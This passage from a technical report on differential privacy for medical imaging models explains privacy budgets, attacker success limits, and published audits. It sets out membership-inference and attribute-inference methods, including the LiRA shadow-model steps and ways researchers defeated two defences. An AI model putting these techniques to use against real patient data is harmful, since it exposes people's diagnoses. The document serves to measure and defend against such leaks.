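| 1 | 0.27 | 55% | 2% | 0.24% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 60% | 3% | 0.48% | 0.74% |
| 4 | 0.92 | 68% | 8% | 1.5% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 1.67 | 80% | 25% | 7.7% | 99.97% |

At an epsilon of 1, the two methods give nearly the same result for the list of 1,000. At 8, the pair alone suggests that the attacker could almost always find the patient, while the Gaussian curve limits the success rate to 7.7%, or about 1 in 13. That is still 77 times the rate of a blind guess, so the model could leak a good deal about her to this attacker, although the attacker would usually name the wrong person.

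An attacker's chances depend heavily on how far they have already narrowed the list of candidates. Berrada and colleagues calculated that at an epsilon of 8, an attacker who faces more than about 18 equally likely candidates succeeds less than half the time. The Gaussian formula puts that threshold at about 21. Six candidates are enough to keep the attacker below 50% at an epsilon of 4, and three are enough at an epsilon of 1.

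Mu also makes budgets easier to compare. An epsilon of 8 at a delta of one in a billion gives slightly more privacy than an epsilon of 6 at a delta of 1 in 100,000, because Gomez and colleagues put $\mu$ at 1.26 for the first and 1.31 for the second. Large imaging datasets often call for a delta below 1 in 100,000, which lowers the risk at the same epsilon. At a delta of one in a million, an epsilon of 8 gives a $\mu$ of 1.53, and the attacker's best chance with the list of 1,000 falls from 7.7% to about 5.9%.

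Adding up several releases is easier too. The squares of their $\mu$ values add, so releases with $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ together have

$$\mu = \sqrt{\mu_1^2 + \mu_2^2}.$$

For the hospital that releases two classifiers trained with Gaussian noise, each at an epsilon of 4, the combined $\mu$ is about 1.3. This corresponds to an epsilon of about 6 at a delta of 0.00001, instead of the 8 that adding the two epsilons gives.

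An attacker of the kind these limits are calculated for can come close to reaching them. Gomez and colleagues point to audits in which attackers did so, although those attackers could choose the entire training dataset, often a very artificial one. An ordinary attacker may succeed much less often.

### One bound for three kinds of attack

So far the trade-off curve has mostly described membership inference, but patients may care more about someone learning their diagnosis or recovering their image. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, proved that one formula covers all of these:

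$$\text{success} \le 1 - f(\text{baseline}).$$

The attacker knows the training method and every record except the patient's. About her record the attacker has only a prior, meaning a set of possibilities with a probability for each. The baseline is the best chance of success from the prior alone, and "success" is the chance after seeing the model. What counts as success depends on the attack:

- In attribute inference, the attacker must name the patient's diagnosis or another attribute. The baseline is the probability of the likeliest answer.
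- In reconstruction, the attacker must produce an image within some chosen distance of the real one. The baseline is the chance that the best single guess would be close enough.
- In singling out, which stands in for re-identification, the attacker must produce a description that fits the patient's record and none of the known ones. The baseline depends on how specific the description has to be, since a vague one is more likely to fit by luck.

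The proof starts with one possible version of the patient's record. A membership attacker could use any attack on that record as a test, by checking whether the attack's guess fits the record. The trade-off curve therefore limits how much more often the guess fits when training used the record than when it did not. A model trained without the record gives the attacker no new information about it, so guesses from such a model can't beat the baseline on average over the prior. The last step averages over all possible versions of the record. The limit still holds because $1 - f$ is concave, so its value at an average is at least the average of its values.

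The attacker's success rate sometimes has a lower limit than the formula gives. Suppose the attacker is choosing between two equally likely diagnoses, and the model has an epsilon of 8 under the replace-one definition. The general formula allows a success rate of up to 95%. Kulynych and colleagues also prove a tighter limit for questions with only two answers, which is 80% here, but their proof requires replace-one. Under add-or-remove, the limit remains 95%, because in the worst case the two versions of the record push the network in opposite directions.

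#### Advantage over the baseline

An attacker's success rate means little without a baseline. If 1% of patients have a disease, an attacker who guesses that a given patient doesn't have it will be right 99% of the time without using the model. Kulynych and colleagues therefore report the advantage, which is the success rate minus the baseline. Their formula gives an upper bound on the advantage of $1 - f(\text{baseline}) - \text{baseline}$.

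When the attacker's baseline is unknown, we can use the largest advantage over all possible baselines, which for Gaussian noise is $2\Phi(\mu/2) - 1$. With a delta of 0.00001 again, this is about 11 percentage points at an epsilon of 1, 20 at 2, 36 at 4 and 60 at 8. The worst case at an epsilon of 8 is an attacker whose chance of success rises from 20% without the model to as much as 80% with it. Attackers who start with a much lower or higher chance have less to gain.

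Standard accounting software can calculate this worst-case advantage directly, because it equals a procedure's delta at an epsilon of zero. It is probably the best single number for a model that anyone can download, since the hospital can't know what every future attacker will already know.

Kulynych and colleagues applied their method to the 2020 US Census, whose published tables include differentially private noise. The state-level data has an epsilon of 10.6 at a delta of one in ten billion. The table shows the attacker's worst-case advantage in percentage points, calculated by three methods.

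| Method | Worst-case advantage |
|---|---|
| Epsilon and delta alone | more than 99 |
| An earlier bound using Rényi differential privacy | 73 |
| The trade-off curve | 52 |

All three figures describe the same published data. The first suggests that the noise is nearly useless against a strong attacker, while the last shows that it gives substantial but far from complete protection. But the state-level tables cover only one of eight levels of geographic detail. For the Census Bureau's algorithm as a whole, Gomez and colleagues calculate a $\mu$ of 2.7, which corresponds to a worst-case advantage of about 82 points.

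A more exact calculation can also improve accuracy. Kulynych and colleagues find that developers who set the highest risk they will accept and calculate the noise from it (calibration) need about 20% less noise than the earlier Rényi method requires. When the researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model, to classify the sentiment of short texts with the worst-case advantage capped at 15 points, accuracy rose from 52% to 70%.

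That gain may be unusually large. The task has two possible answers, so 52% accuracy is barely better than guessing, and slightly less noise was enough for the model to start learning. In a similar experiment on small photographs with a cap of 25 points, accuracy rose only from 65% to 68%. The researchers did not test medical images.

#### Choosing an honest baseline

The result is only as reliable as the baseline. Kulynych and colleagues warn that setting the baseline too low can make a release look safer than it is, and they call for an open process to justify the choice. For example, a hospital might publish a classifier with an epsilon of 8 and state that an attacker has at most a 7.7% chance of picking the right patient from a list of 1,000 candidates. But if the attacker knows the patient's age, sex and date of scan, the list may shrink to 20 people, which raises the limit to 51% for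 the same model.

One approach is to model attackers with different amounts of knowledge. A "marketer" who targets nobody in particular might guess a patient's HIV status from how common HIV is in the population. A "journalist" could look up the patient's background and start with a better guess. If the hospital can't rule out a well-informed attacker, the worst-case advantage is safer to quote than a figure that assumes one particular starting guess.

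An attacker must single out a patient's record to re-identify the patient, but singling out is not enough. An attacker might work out that exactly one record belongs to a woman over 80 with a pacemaker and a curved spine, but would still need another source to find her name. A limit on singling out therefore limits re-identification only in the sense of linking a name to a record. Some definitions of re-identification also include inferring facts about a person, which singling out does not cover.

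All these limits apply to one privacy unit, so a patient with several images is at higher risk if the stated epsilon covers only one image.

### Calculate the curve for a training run

Whoever has the training settings can calculate the curve directly, without going through epsilon. The calculation needs only the noise multiplier, the sampling rate and the number of steps, which many papers list. Gomez and colleagues recommend this procedure:

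1. Use a numerical privacy accountant to calculate the trade-off curve from the distribution of the privacy loss (the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities).
2. Find the smallest $\mu$ whose Gaussian curve never promises more privacy than the calculated one. This $\mu$ is a valid guarantee even if the two curves differ in shape.
3. Measure the gap between the curves, which the researchers call regret. If it is below 0.01, then $\mu$ overstates the worst-case advantage by at most 2 percentage points and is good enough to report alone.

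Two free Python packages can do most of these calculations. gdpnum returns $\mu$ and the regret. In its worked example, a noise multiplier of 9.4, a sampling rate of 0.328 and 2,000 steps give a $\mu$ of 1.57 with a regret of 0.001. riskcal gives the attacker's lowest rate of missed members at any chosen rate of false alarms, and the worst-case advantage. Its documentation labels it a research prototype and advises extra care in production. Both can use dp-accounting, a more general library for privacy calculations.

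When there is plenty of noise, the rule of thumb for epsilon, $B\sqrt{T}/(\sigma N)$, is much closer to $\mu$ than to epsilon, so it can serve as a quick check of $\mu$ by hand. For the settings in the gdpnum example, it gives 1.56, almost exactly the calculated $\mu$, whereas epsilon is about 7.4 at a delta of 0.00001. With little noise, the rule underestimates $\mu$, so it can't replace a privacy accountant.

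If a study shuffled its data, a cautious estimate of $\mu$ is the square root of the number of passes through the data, divided by the noise multiplier.

Gomez and colleagues found that the Gaussian curve fits well whenever the noise multiplier is at least 2 and training takes at least 400 steps. Medical imaging studies don't always meet this condition. For example, Ziller and colleagues used noise multipliers well below 2 on RadImageNet at epsilons of 1 and 8. The fit may still be good then, but it needs checking. If it is poor, Gomez and colleagues recommend reporting the tightest guarantee available, such as the full curve, alongside epsilon.

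The conversion fails for some procedures. The program that publishes each patient's scan with probability delta has no finite $\mu$, because no amount of Gaussian noise is equivalent to a complete leak. Some methods that train a model privately without DP-SGD also have no known exact curve.

Readers often have only the epsilon and delta from a paper's abstract. According to the riskcal documentation, converting a single pair loses much information for most procedures. If the study used DP-SGD with independently drawn batches and ample noise, the Gaussian table gives a reasonable estimate of the worst-case attacker's chances. If the study used another method, or doesn't say how it trained the model, only the limits from the definition of differential privacy are certain, and at an epsilon of 8 they rule out very little.

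## What membership inference attacks achieve at each budget

The limits calculated from epsilon hold for any attacker, however well informed. Real attackers often fall far short of them, but some come close. How close they come depends mostly on what they can see and control during training, and on how unusual the patient's scan is.

### Comparing models trained with and without a scan

A hospital's classifier might be 99.3% confident in the diagnosis a patient's doctors made from her X-ray. That alone is little evidence that the X-ray was in the training data, because any good classifier might be very confident about an easy X-ray.

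To judge whether the figure is unusually high, the attacker trains imitation classifiers, called shadow models, on similar X-rays, and includes hers in the training data of about half of them. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, describe how LiRA, a highly effective attack from 2022, uses these models:

1. Run her X-ray through every shadow model and record the confidence in the correct diagnosis.
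2. Convert each confidence to log odds, so that the values roughly follow a bell curve.
3. Fit one bell curve to the values from models that trained on her X-ray, and another to the values from models that didn't.
4. Find the hospital classifier's value on both curves, and divide the height of the "in" curve there by the height of the "out" curve.

For example, the shadow models might be 98% confident if they trained on her X-ray and 88% confident if they didn't. In log odds, these are about 4 and 2. If both curves have a standard deviation of 1, the hospital model's 99.3% confidence, or 5 in log odds, is about 55 times as likely under the "in" curve as under the "out" curve. The attacker answers "in" whenever this ratio is above a chosen threshold.

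Training new models for every patient would take a lot of computation. A version of LiRA that requires less computation uses only shadow models trained without the patient's X-ray, and measures how unusual the hospital model's output for that X-ray would be among the shadow models' outputs. The attacker can then test thousands of patients with one set of shadow models.

### Why a few confident hits matter more than average accuracy

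Suppose an attacker has X-rays from 10,000 people, 100 of whom were in the training set. One attack correctly flags 60% of the members but also wrongly flags 40% of the others. That is 60 members and 3,960 other people, so anyone it flags has a 1.5% chance of having been in the training set. Another attack flags 4% of the members and 0.1% of the others. Its balanced accuracy is 52%, compared with 60% for the first. But it flags 4 members and about 10 other people, so anyone it flags has a 29% chance of having been in the training set.

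For this reason, researchers now usually report the true positive rate at a fixed, low false positive rate, but even that is normally an average over many people. Jälkö and colleagues cite an experiment in which attacks with a false positive rate of 0.1% identified 4% of members on average, but could identify the most exposed record 99.9% of the time. If an attacker initially thought there was a 1% chance that this record was a member, a positive result would raise that to 91%.

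Differential privacy limits the risk for every record, including the most exposed one. With Gaussian noise, an epsilon of 8 and a delta of 1 in 100,000, any attack with a 0.1% false alarm rate could detect a given training image at most 7.7% of the time.

Measuring the risk to one patient takes many shadow models, so researchers often pool attack scores across patients and apply a single threshold. Jälkö and colleagues show that the false alarm rate can differ from patient to patient, even if the pooled rate is 0.1%. This can change which of two defences appears more private.

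They also found that the usual way of building shadow models exaggerates the risk. Researchers rarely have enough patients to use new ones for each model, so they draw every training set from the same fixed collection. The models then resemble each other too closely, which makes both bell curves too narrow and too easy to tell apart. If each training set contains half the collection, the measured variance may be only about half the true value.

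The effect is moderate when measured by the area under the curve (AUC). AUC is the chance that a model trained on a record scores higher than one that wasn't. If all the variation comes from the choice of patients, a true AUC of 70% would appear as 77%.

### Two early experiments on medical images

In *Membership Inference Attacks on Deep Regression Models for Neuroimaging*, Gupta, Stripelis and colleagues (2021) attacked two networks that estimate a person's age from a brain MRI scan. The networks were trained on scans of 7,312 healthy volunteers from UK Biobank, a large British health study. Both had overfitted. One had an average error of 0.8 years on its training scans and 2.9 years on new ones.

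The attacker had 1,500 scans from the training set and 1,500 others, and trained a separate network to tell the two groups apart. The researchers then tested the attack on scans it had not seen, half of them from the training set, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Using only the predicted and true ages, the attack was right 76% of the time against one brain-age network and 82% against the other. Access to the networks' gradients raised these figures only to 78% and 83%, so keeping the parameters secret would have helped very little.

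Giving an attacker 1,500 known members is a generous assumption. In another test, the attacker trained a shadow model on 5,000 scans from the same population without knowing which were members. The attack was still right 72% and 74% of the time, although these scans overlapped with the real training set. In a simulation of eight institutions that trained a model jointly without pooling their scans, attacks by one institution on another succeeded less often on average, but some were right more than 80% of the time.

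Gupta and colleagues then retrained the networks using DP-SGD with varying amounts of noise. At a delta of one in a million, every guarantee with an epsilon below 100 destroyed the networks' accuracy. Weaker guarantees still made the attacks much less successful, though the age estimates became much worse. Formally, guarantees with an epsilon above 100 provide essentially no protection, since they bound the change in an outcome's probability only by a factor of more than $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$. The noise probably helped by reducing overfitting, which was closely tied to the attacks' success.

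At the same delta, an epsilon of 8 would have limited any attack on single scans to about 78% accuracy, ruling out the 83% attack, but no usable network existed at that budget to test. This result is now mainly of historical interest, since Berrada and colleagues have trained chest X-ray classifiers at epsilons of 1 and 8.

In *Privacy in Practice*, Lange, Schneider and colleagues (2022) did measure attacks at low budgets. They trained networks to detect COVID-19 in a collection of 9,040 chest X-rays, 60% of them normal, and tested several network designs at each epsilon, with a delta of 1 in 10,000. The attacker saw only the networks' outputs but could use the full training and test sets to develop the attack. The table gives the best diagnostic accuracy and the attacker's average advantage, here the true positive rate minus the false positive rate.

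| Epsilon | Best diagnostic accuracy | Attacker's average advantage |
|---|---|---|
| No differential privacy | 96.8% | 23–25 points |
| 10 | 85.5% | 22–23 points |
| 1 | 75.2% | 20–22 points |
| 0.1 | 73.0% | 20–22 points |

The researchers concluded that differential privacy had a limited effect on these attacks. They still preferred an epsilon of 10 to no guarantee, because someone might later find a better attack.

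The attack advantage at an epsilon of 0.1 is too large to be a real leak from a correctly trained network. If delta is ignored, differential privacy allows an advantage of at most 5 points at that budget. Lange and colleagues compared their results with a looser limit of about 10 points and found that every working model exceeded it. They suggest that the limit relied on an assumption about the networks' errors that didn't hold in practice. The 5-point limit doesn't need that assumption, so either the training did not satisfy its stated epsilon or the attack scores were too high.

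The problem seems more likely to lie in the attack scores. In the same experiments, one network for recognising handwritten digits was right only 10% of the time at an epsilon of 1, no better than guessing, yet the attacks still appeared to have an advantage of 15 to 17 points against it. A network that has learned so little is unlikely to have memorised its training images. The researchers also ran four kinds of attack each time and kept the strongest result, which raises the score even if nothing leaks. Most of the apparent advantage against the COVID-19 networks may therefore be measurement error, and the table is poor evidence that an epsilon of 10 protects patients as well as an epsilon of 1.

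### Some patients are far more exposed than the average

Both experiments reported only averages. In an audit published in *Nature* in June 2026, Moritz Knolle and colleagues instead measured the risk to individual patients in seven established medical datasets. Each model used a different type of data, such as images, electrocardiograms or electronic health records. According to the Technical University of Munich's *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), the attacks failed for a large share of the data but could link some patients to a model with nearly 100% certainty.

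The attacker needed access to the model, a copy of the patient's record, and computers that could train models on similar data. An attacker might get the model through a hospital network and the record through a cyberattack. As with the HIV clinic's classifier, membership in the training data can be enough to reveal a disease. One of the researchers' examples is a model that uses routine blood tests to predict whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer, where membership can reveal that the patient has cancer.

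Patients from underrepresented groups were significantly easier to identify. These groups could be defined by a disease, a demographic characteristic or how a hospital collected the data, according to Ntumba, writing for Imperial College London, whose researchers took part. More patients were at high risk when the models were larger and more complex.

Narrow bell curves alone probably do not explain the near-certain attacks. If shadow models trained on half of a fixed collection gave an AUC of 99%, correcting for the missing variation would lower it only to about 95%. A patient at that risk would get little reassurance from knowing that attacks on most other people failed.

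Both universities recommend differential privacy, but neither gives an epsilon or reports how well the attacks worked against privately trained models. DP-SGD adds noise to the gradients rather than the training data, and that noise can make a model less accurate. Georg Kaissis, one of the study's senior authors, simplifies this when he describes differential privacy as small changes to the training data that do not affect the model's calculations.

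With Gaussian noise, a differential privacy guarantee limits the balanced accuracy of membership inference to about 80% at an epsilon of 8 and 55% at 1. These limits rule out near-certain identification even for the patient with the most unusual scan, unless she has several images in the dataset and the guarantee covers only one.

### Audits plant records that are easy to remember

Privacy audits of DP-SGD, like those that exposed the problem with shuffled batches, deliberately test the worst case. The auditor inserts a target record, called a canary, that should be easy to detect. The attack's error rates give a lower bound on the true epsilon.

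How well a membership inference attack works at a given budget depends on what the auditor can see and control. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) separates the two. An auditor may see the parameters after every training step or only the finished model. Some auditors can plant an image, while others can choose the planted record's gradient directly, even one that no real image would produce.

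Modi and colleagues consider the most realistic auditor to be one who plants an image and sees only the finished model. A hospital can limit an outside attacker to these powers by computing its own gradients and not publishing intermediate versions of the model. Hospitals that train a model jointly may exchange intermediate versions, so an attacker at one of them could see more than the finished model.

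In August 2026, Modi and colleagues reported audits of this kind at epsilons from 2 to 10. They used standard benchmarks, including handwritten digits and small colour photographs, instead of medical data. For each audit they trained 400 models, half of them with a canary. At a stated epsilon of 10, a blank canary image among the digits gave a measured epsilon of 3.71. Other canaries, including images with the wrong label and images altered to fool the network, gave measured values from 2.45 to 3.46 on digits and from 0.47 to 2.93 on photographs.

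If the true epsilon were 3.71, the attacker's best balanced accuracy would be about 67%, compared with the 84% or so that the guarantee allows at an epsilon of 10. However, the 3.71 figure depends on two shortcuts, which Modi and colleagues disclose and earlier audits also used.

One shortcut is to try many attack thresholds and report the highest resulting epsilon, without correcting for the number of tries. The other is to measure the attack at one false positive rate and assume that the rest of the trade-off curve is Gaussian. The auditor can then calculate an epsilon at a very small delta from relatively few models, but the result can be wrong if the real curve has a different shape.

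Modi and colleagues also measured leakage without these shortcuts, choosing the threshold on half of the models, testing it on the other half, and not assuming a Gaussian curve. The blank digit's measured epsilon fell from 3.71 to 0.18. Across the main tests on digits, photographs and shopping records, the measured epsilon was zero in all but one case at stated budgets of 2 to 8, and never exceeded 0.40 at a budget of 10.

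Information could have leaked despite these zeros, because the test half contained only 100 models with the canary and 100 without. Even if an attack made no mistakes on them, the auditor could prove an epsilon of only about 3.5, because an error rate of up to 3% would still be plausible. Proving a higher epsilon would take many more models, especially with a weak attack.

### Some published audit results are too high

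Several influential audits used whichever threshold turned out best. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026) showed in October that the resulting lower bounds are not valid at their stated confidence.

With a limited number of runs, measured error rates differ between thresholds partly by chance. An auditor who keeps the threshold with the best result therefore tends to keep one that did well partly by luck. The usual confidence interval accounts for chance at one threshold chosen in advance, but not for choosing the best of many.

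To measure the effect, Dorseuil and colleagues simulated audits of Gaussian noise whose true leakage they knew. In each setting they ran 10,000 audits at a stated confidence level of 95%, so at most 5% should have given too high a figure, but in the worst setting 19% did. Larger samples brought the figures closer to the truth but increased the share that were too high.

An auditor can correct the bias by choosing the threshold on one part of the data and testing it on the rest, or by widening the confidence interval to allow for every threshold tried. Dorseuil and colleagues suggest defaulting to K-fold selection, which repeats the split several times and adjusts for the repetition. The auditor must choose the method before seeing the attack scores, because picking the best of several valid results would bring the bias back.

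They then repeated six published audits and recalculated the results. In one, the auditor saw only the finished model but could choose its starting parameters to make the canary stand out. The measured epsilon fell from 0.63 to 0.16 (74%) at a stated epsilon of 1, and from 9.14 to 8.06 (12%) at a stated epsilon of 10. Across the audits that had used the invalid method, the corrected figures were 5% to 93% lower. One older audit had chosen its threshold properly, and K-fold selection raised its results by 16% to 40%.

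The table shows the highest average corrected value for each of five kinds of auditor. The last column converts the value at a stated epsilon of 8 into the attacker's best balanced accuracy, assuming Gaussian noise and a delta of 1 in 100,000. The guarantee itself allows an accuracy of up to 80%.

| Auditor's powers | Stated epsilon 1 | Stated epsilon 4 | Stated epsilon 8 | Accuracy at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
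| Plants an image and sees the finished model | 0.20 | 0.88 | 1.10 | 56% |
| Same, but also chooses the starting parameters | 0.16 | 2.74 | not tested | not tested |
| Looks inside one training run with many canaries | 0.47 | 2.13 | 4.39 | 69% |
| Looks inside many runs and chooses the canary's gradient | 0.04 | 1.84 | 5.38 | 72% |
| Chooses the canary's gradient but sees only the starting and final parameters | 0.49 | 3.01 | 6.60 | 76% |

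The rows come from different datasets, networks and numbers of training runs, so small differences between them mean little. The last row has the highest values even though its attacker sees less of the training, and seeing less cannot make an attacker stronger. That audit used 5,000 training runs for each result, which makes high leakage easier to prove.

The corrected figures are also probably lower than they need to be. In the simulations, the valid methods overestimated in fewer than 0.5% of audits, when 5% would have been acceptable. Dorseuil and colleagues therefore still regard the uncorrected figures as informative estimates, but not proof.

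An auditor who picks the best threshold without correcting for that choice could wrongly flag up to one in five correct programs as faulty, instead of one in twenty. The problem with shuffled batches is probably too large to be such a false alarm. Annamalai and colleagues measured an epsilon of 3.46 where the stated value was 1, and their figure would remain well above 1 even if it needed a correction as large as those for similar values here.

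### How close different attackers come to the guarantee

An attacker who can choose the canary's gradient can learn almost as much as the guarantee allows. At a stated epsilon of 8, audits have proved leakage equivalent to an epsilon of 6.6, which corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 76%, compared with a limit of 80%. DP-SGD has no large safety margin that would justify treating a budget of 8 as if it were 1. A hospital that trains a model jointly with others, or lets outsiders see each training step, should assume that the stated epsilon describes its risk.

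Measured leakage is much lower when an attacker has only the finished classifier and a patient's X-ray. The corrected audit with a planted image proved an epsilon of 1.1 at a stated 8, which corresponds to 56% attack accuracy. When Modi and colleagues repeated their blank-digit audit with 1,000 models, they measured an epsilon of 4.01 at a stated 10, or about 68% accuracy if both shortcuts are valid. Most ordinary scans should be harder to detect than these canaries, which the auditors designed to stand out. The gap between measured and stated epsilon could shrink if the attacker had supplied the network's starting parameters, as the publisher of a popular pretrained model could. With such parameters, the audit proved an epsilon of 8.06 at a stated 10.

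At an epsilon of 1, the choice of attacker makes little difference, because the guarantee limits attack accuracy to 55% and the strongest corrected audit proved about 53%.

A margin that depends on weak attackers can disappear when someone finds a better attack. HAMP, a defence without a privacy proof, disguises how confident a network is in its answers. Other researchers got around it by ignoring confidence and checking which of 18 shifted and flipped versions of each image the network still labelled as it had been trained to. In a repeat of this attack, Modi and colleagues caught 28.5% of the mislabelled canaries at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. Under Gaussian noise at an epsilon of 8, no attack could catch a single image more than 7.7% of the time at that false alarm rate.

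Developers can also lower the measured leakage without changing epsilon. Modi and colleagues use a filter that drops the images with the largest gradients during training, and they prove that this doesn't weaken the guarantee. In most of their tests with planted images, measured leakage fell to nearly zero, usually with little loss of accuracy. But the filter discarded 8% to 10% of the images in the digit and photograph datasets. In a medical dataset, many of the discarded images might show rare diseases that doctors would want the classifier to recognise. Modi and colleagues also defeated the filter by planting two groups of gradients that normally cancelled each other out. The filter removed one group, which left the other exposed.

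None of these DP-SGD audits used medical images, so their figures are only a rough guide for patients. At an epsilon of 8, a patient with a typical chest X-ray in a large collection probably faces a risk near the bottom of the range, with an attacker perhaps a few percentage points more accurate than a coin flip. The scan of a patient with a rare disease or unusual anatomy may affect the network more like a canary does. For her, the 80% limit is safer to rely on than the 56% that an auditor achieved with a planted picture of clothing.

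## Judge the risk of inferring a diagnosis or other attribute

An attacker with a hospital's classifier and a patient's X-ray may be able to infer her age, her sex or an illness she has told nobody about. The classifier may have memorised part of her record, such as her diagnosis, or learned a pattern from thousands of other patients that also applies to her. Differential privacy limits only what the attacker gains from her own record.

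Running the same attack on people whose scans the hospital never used distinguishes the two cases. If it works just as well on them, the attacker is exploiting a pattern in the population.

### Inferences about people outside the dataset

Such patterns can reveal a patient's sex and age. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) tested five networks that turn a brain scan into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the image. None of the networks had been trained to recognise sex, but a separate classifier could predict it from the embeddings of people outside the classifier's training data. On two datasets, its balanced accuracy was 91% and 95% with the most revealing network, and 68% and 69% with the least revealing. *Demographic Predictability in 3D CT Foundation Embeddings* (2024) likewise reports excellent predictions of age and sex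 from chest CT scans. Race was harder to predict, but it was also difficult to test because 94% of the patients were White.

Someone could use a network trained at an epsilon of 1 to make the same predictions. The noise might make them less accurate, but only by making the network worse at reading scans in general.

*Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy* (Pathiraja and Reiter, 2026) compares the attacker's odds that a person has a disease when her record is in the data with the odds when it is not. The ratio of these odds is the product of two factors, one for what the release reveals about her record and one for what her participation reveals by itself. At the HIV clinic, participation gives away the diagnosis before the hospital releases anything. Epsilon limits only the factor that comes from the release.

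### The imputation debate

Imputation fills gaps in survey data by predicting the missing values from the known ones. In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans (2022) asked whether published attribute inference attacks do more than this.

A network was trained on 50,000 Texas hospital records to predict which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had. The attacker knew everything in the records of 10,000 of these patients except whether they were Hispanic, and had to name the 100 most likely to be Hispanic. The attacker also had between 50 and 5,000 complete records of other patients from which to learn the usual patterns. The table shows the share of the 100 named patients who were Hispanic. Guessing at random would be right 28% of the time.

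| Attacker's access to the network | 5,000 other records | 500 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imputation only) | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| Outputs | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| Parameters | 64% | 51% | 50% |
| Parameters, network trained at an epsilon of 1 | 62% | 57% | 52% |

With 5,000 records, the network added almost nothing to imputation. With 50, an attacker who could look inside the network did twice as well as one without it, by combining imputation with the signal from the ten neurons whose activity correlated best with ethnicity.

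Training at an epsilon of 1 cut the network's own accuracy from 46% to 30% but did not reduce the attack's success, as one would expect if the attack exploits population patterns. At that epsilon, with 5,000 other records, the attack was correct for 62% of the patients it named from the training set and 59% of those it named from outside it. Combining the same information another way gave a wider gap, 62% against 55%, so the experiment does not rule out some leakage from individual records.

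Removing patients from the training data gave similar evidence. In networks trained without differential privacy, the researchers found an average of 39 patients who could be identified as Hispanic from the neurons but not by imputation. After they deleted these patients' records and retrained the networks, about 23 of the 39 could still be identified this way.

An earlier survey, *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice* (2019), argued that enough noise should limit a sensitive attribute's effect on a model's output. That holds for one patient's attribute, but not for a pattern that thousands of patients share. Much of the disagreement comes from using different baselines. According to *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025), two groups called for a baseline in 2014 and used how common each value of the attribute was. Later researchers compared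 an attack's success on people in the training data with its success on people outside it, and differential privacy limits that difference. Jayaraman and Evans also measure how much the attacker gains from having the model, a gain that differential privacy for single records doesn't limit.

Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025), in *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, reply that imputation is an unrealistically strong baseline, because a real attacker rarely has records that match the training data. On a set of census records, attacks that used the model were right about 70% of the time. Imputation was right 74% of the time with well-matched records but 65% with poorly matched ones. The researchers then targeted the groups in which the attribute was most closely tied to the model's prediction. For the most exposed tenth of people, the attack was right 87% of the time, compared with 78% for imputation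 with well-matched records.

This is a good reason to worry about releasing a model, but it isn't evidence that a smaller epsilon would help, because the attack works best where many records in a group share a pattern. Very small groups are an exception, since a pattern shared by only three patients depends heavily on each of them. At an epsilon of 1, the group privacy rule limits what a model reveals about those three together to an epsilon of 3, but for 1,000 patients the limit is meaningless.

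Some researchers regard population inference as ordinary science rather than a privacy violation. Jayaraman and Evans respond that a person harmed by a correct inference doesn't care where it came from, and they consider it a privacy risk when the underlying pattern was not already public. The distinction matters to a hospital mainly because population inference needs a different remedy. Withholding one patient's scan or adding a little more noise won't prevent it, but the hospital can restrict who uses the model or what the model outputs.

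### Evidence from medical images

No published experiment seems to measure attribute inference against a medical imaging model at several privacy budgets. An early study, *Evaluation of Inference Attack Models for Deep Learning on Medical Data* (2020), tested attribute inference and image reconstruction on medical data and proposed altering the labels as a defence. Two studies from November 2026 are more informative about what imaging models reveal, although neither used differential privacy.

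*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied chest X-rays labelled for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Doctors often treat it with a chest tube, so someone who knows the diagnosis can infer a good deal about the treatment. In this dataset, 39% of the images with a pneumothorax also showed a tube, compared with 1% of the others.

Suppose a hospital shares embeddings of the X-rays so that others can detect pneumothorax, but wants to hide who had a tube. The researchers removed simple traces of the tube from the embeddings, but an attack could still often tell which images had one. Among patients with the same diagnosis, where the diagnosis doesn't help, the attack reached an AUC of 77%, compared with 50% for guessing. Across all patients it reached 80%, which made the release look safe because the diagnosis alone gave 89%.

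An attack that does worse than imputation can still reveal something new, so auditors should also compare patients who share the facts the attacker already knows. The estimate is uncertain for patients without a pneumothorax, since only 34 images in each test set showed a tube but no pneumothorax. Each embedding here is computed from one patient's X-ray without added noise, so an epsilon for the network that computed it would not cover the embedding.

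Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, asked whether networks that reveal demographics also reveal membership. They trained sets of 200 small classifiers on chest X-ray embeddings and attacked them with a version of LiRA. How clearly an embedding showed a patient's age, sex or race explained almost none of the patient's risk from membership inference. Erasing simple traces of these attributes left that risk unchanged. Using a larger classifier and training it for longer raised the risk considerably. With one set of embeddings, the attack's AUC rose from 69% to 91%. A hospital therefore shouldn't assume that removing demographic information also protects membership, or the reverse.

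### A condition that 1% of patients have

This example covers only the part of the risk that differential privacy limits. An attacker knows that a patient's X-ray was used to train a classifier, and wants to know whether her doctors labelled it with a condition that 1% of patients have. Answering "no" for every patient is right 99% of the time, so overall accuracy can rise by at most one percentage point, even if the hospital publishes every label.

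That one point doesn't show what happens to the patients who have the condition. Under replace-one differential privacy, changing a patient's label from "no" to "yes" changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, ignoring delta. The odds that a patient has the condition can rise by the same factor, so a 1% chance can rise to at most 2.7% at an epsilon of 1 and 97% at 8, the same ceilings as for a 1% suspicion of membership. If the stated epsilon uses add-or-remove, a changed label counts as two changes, so the odds can rise by $e^{2\varepsilon}$, and a 1% chance can reach 6.9% at an epsilon of 1.

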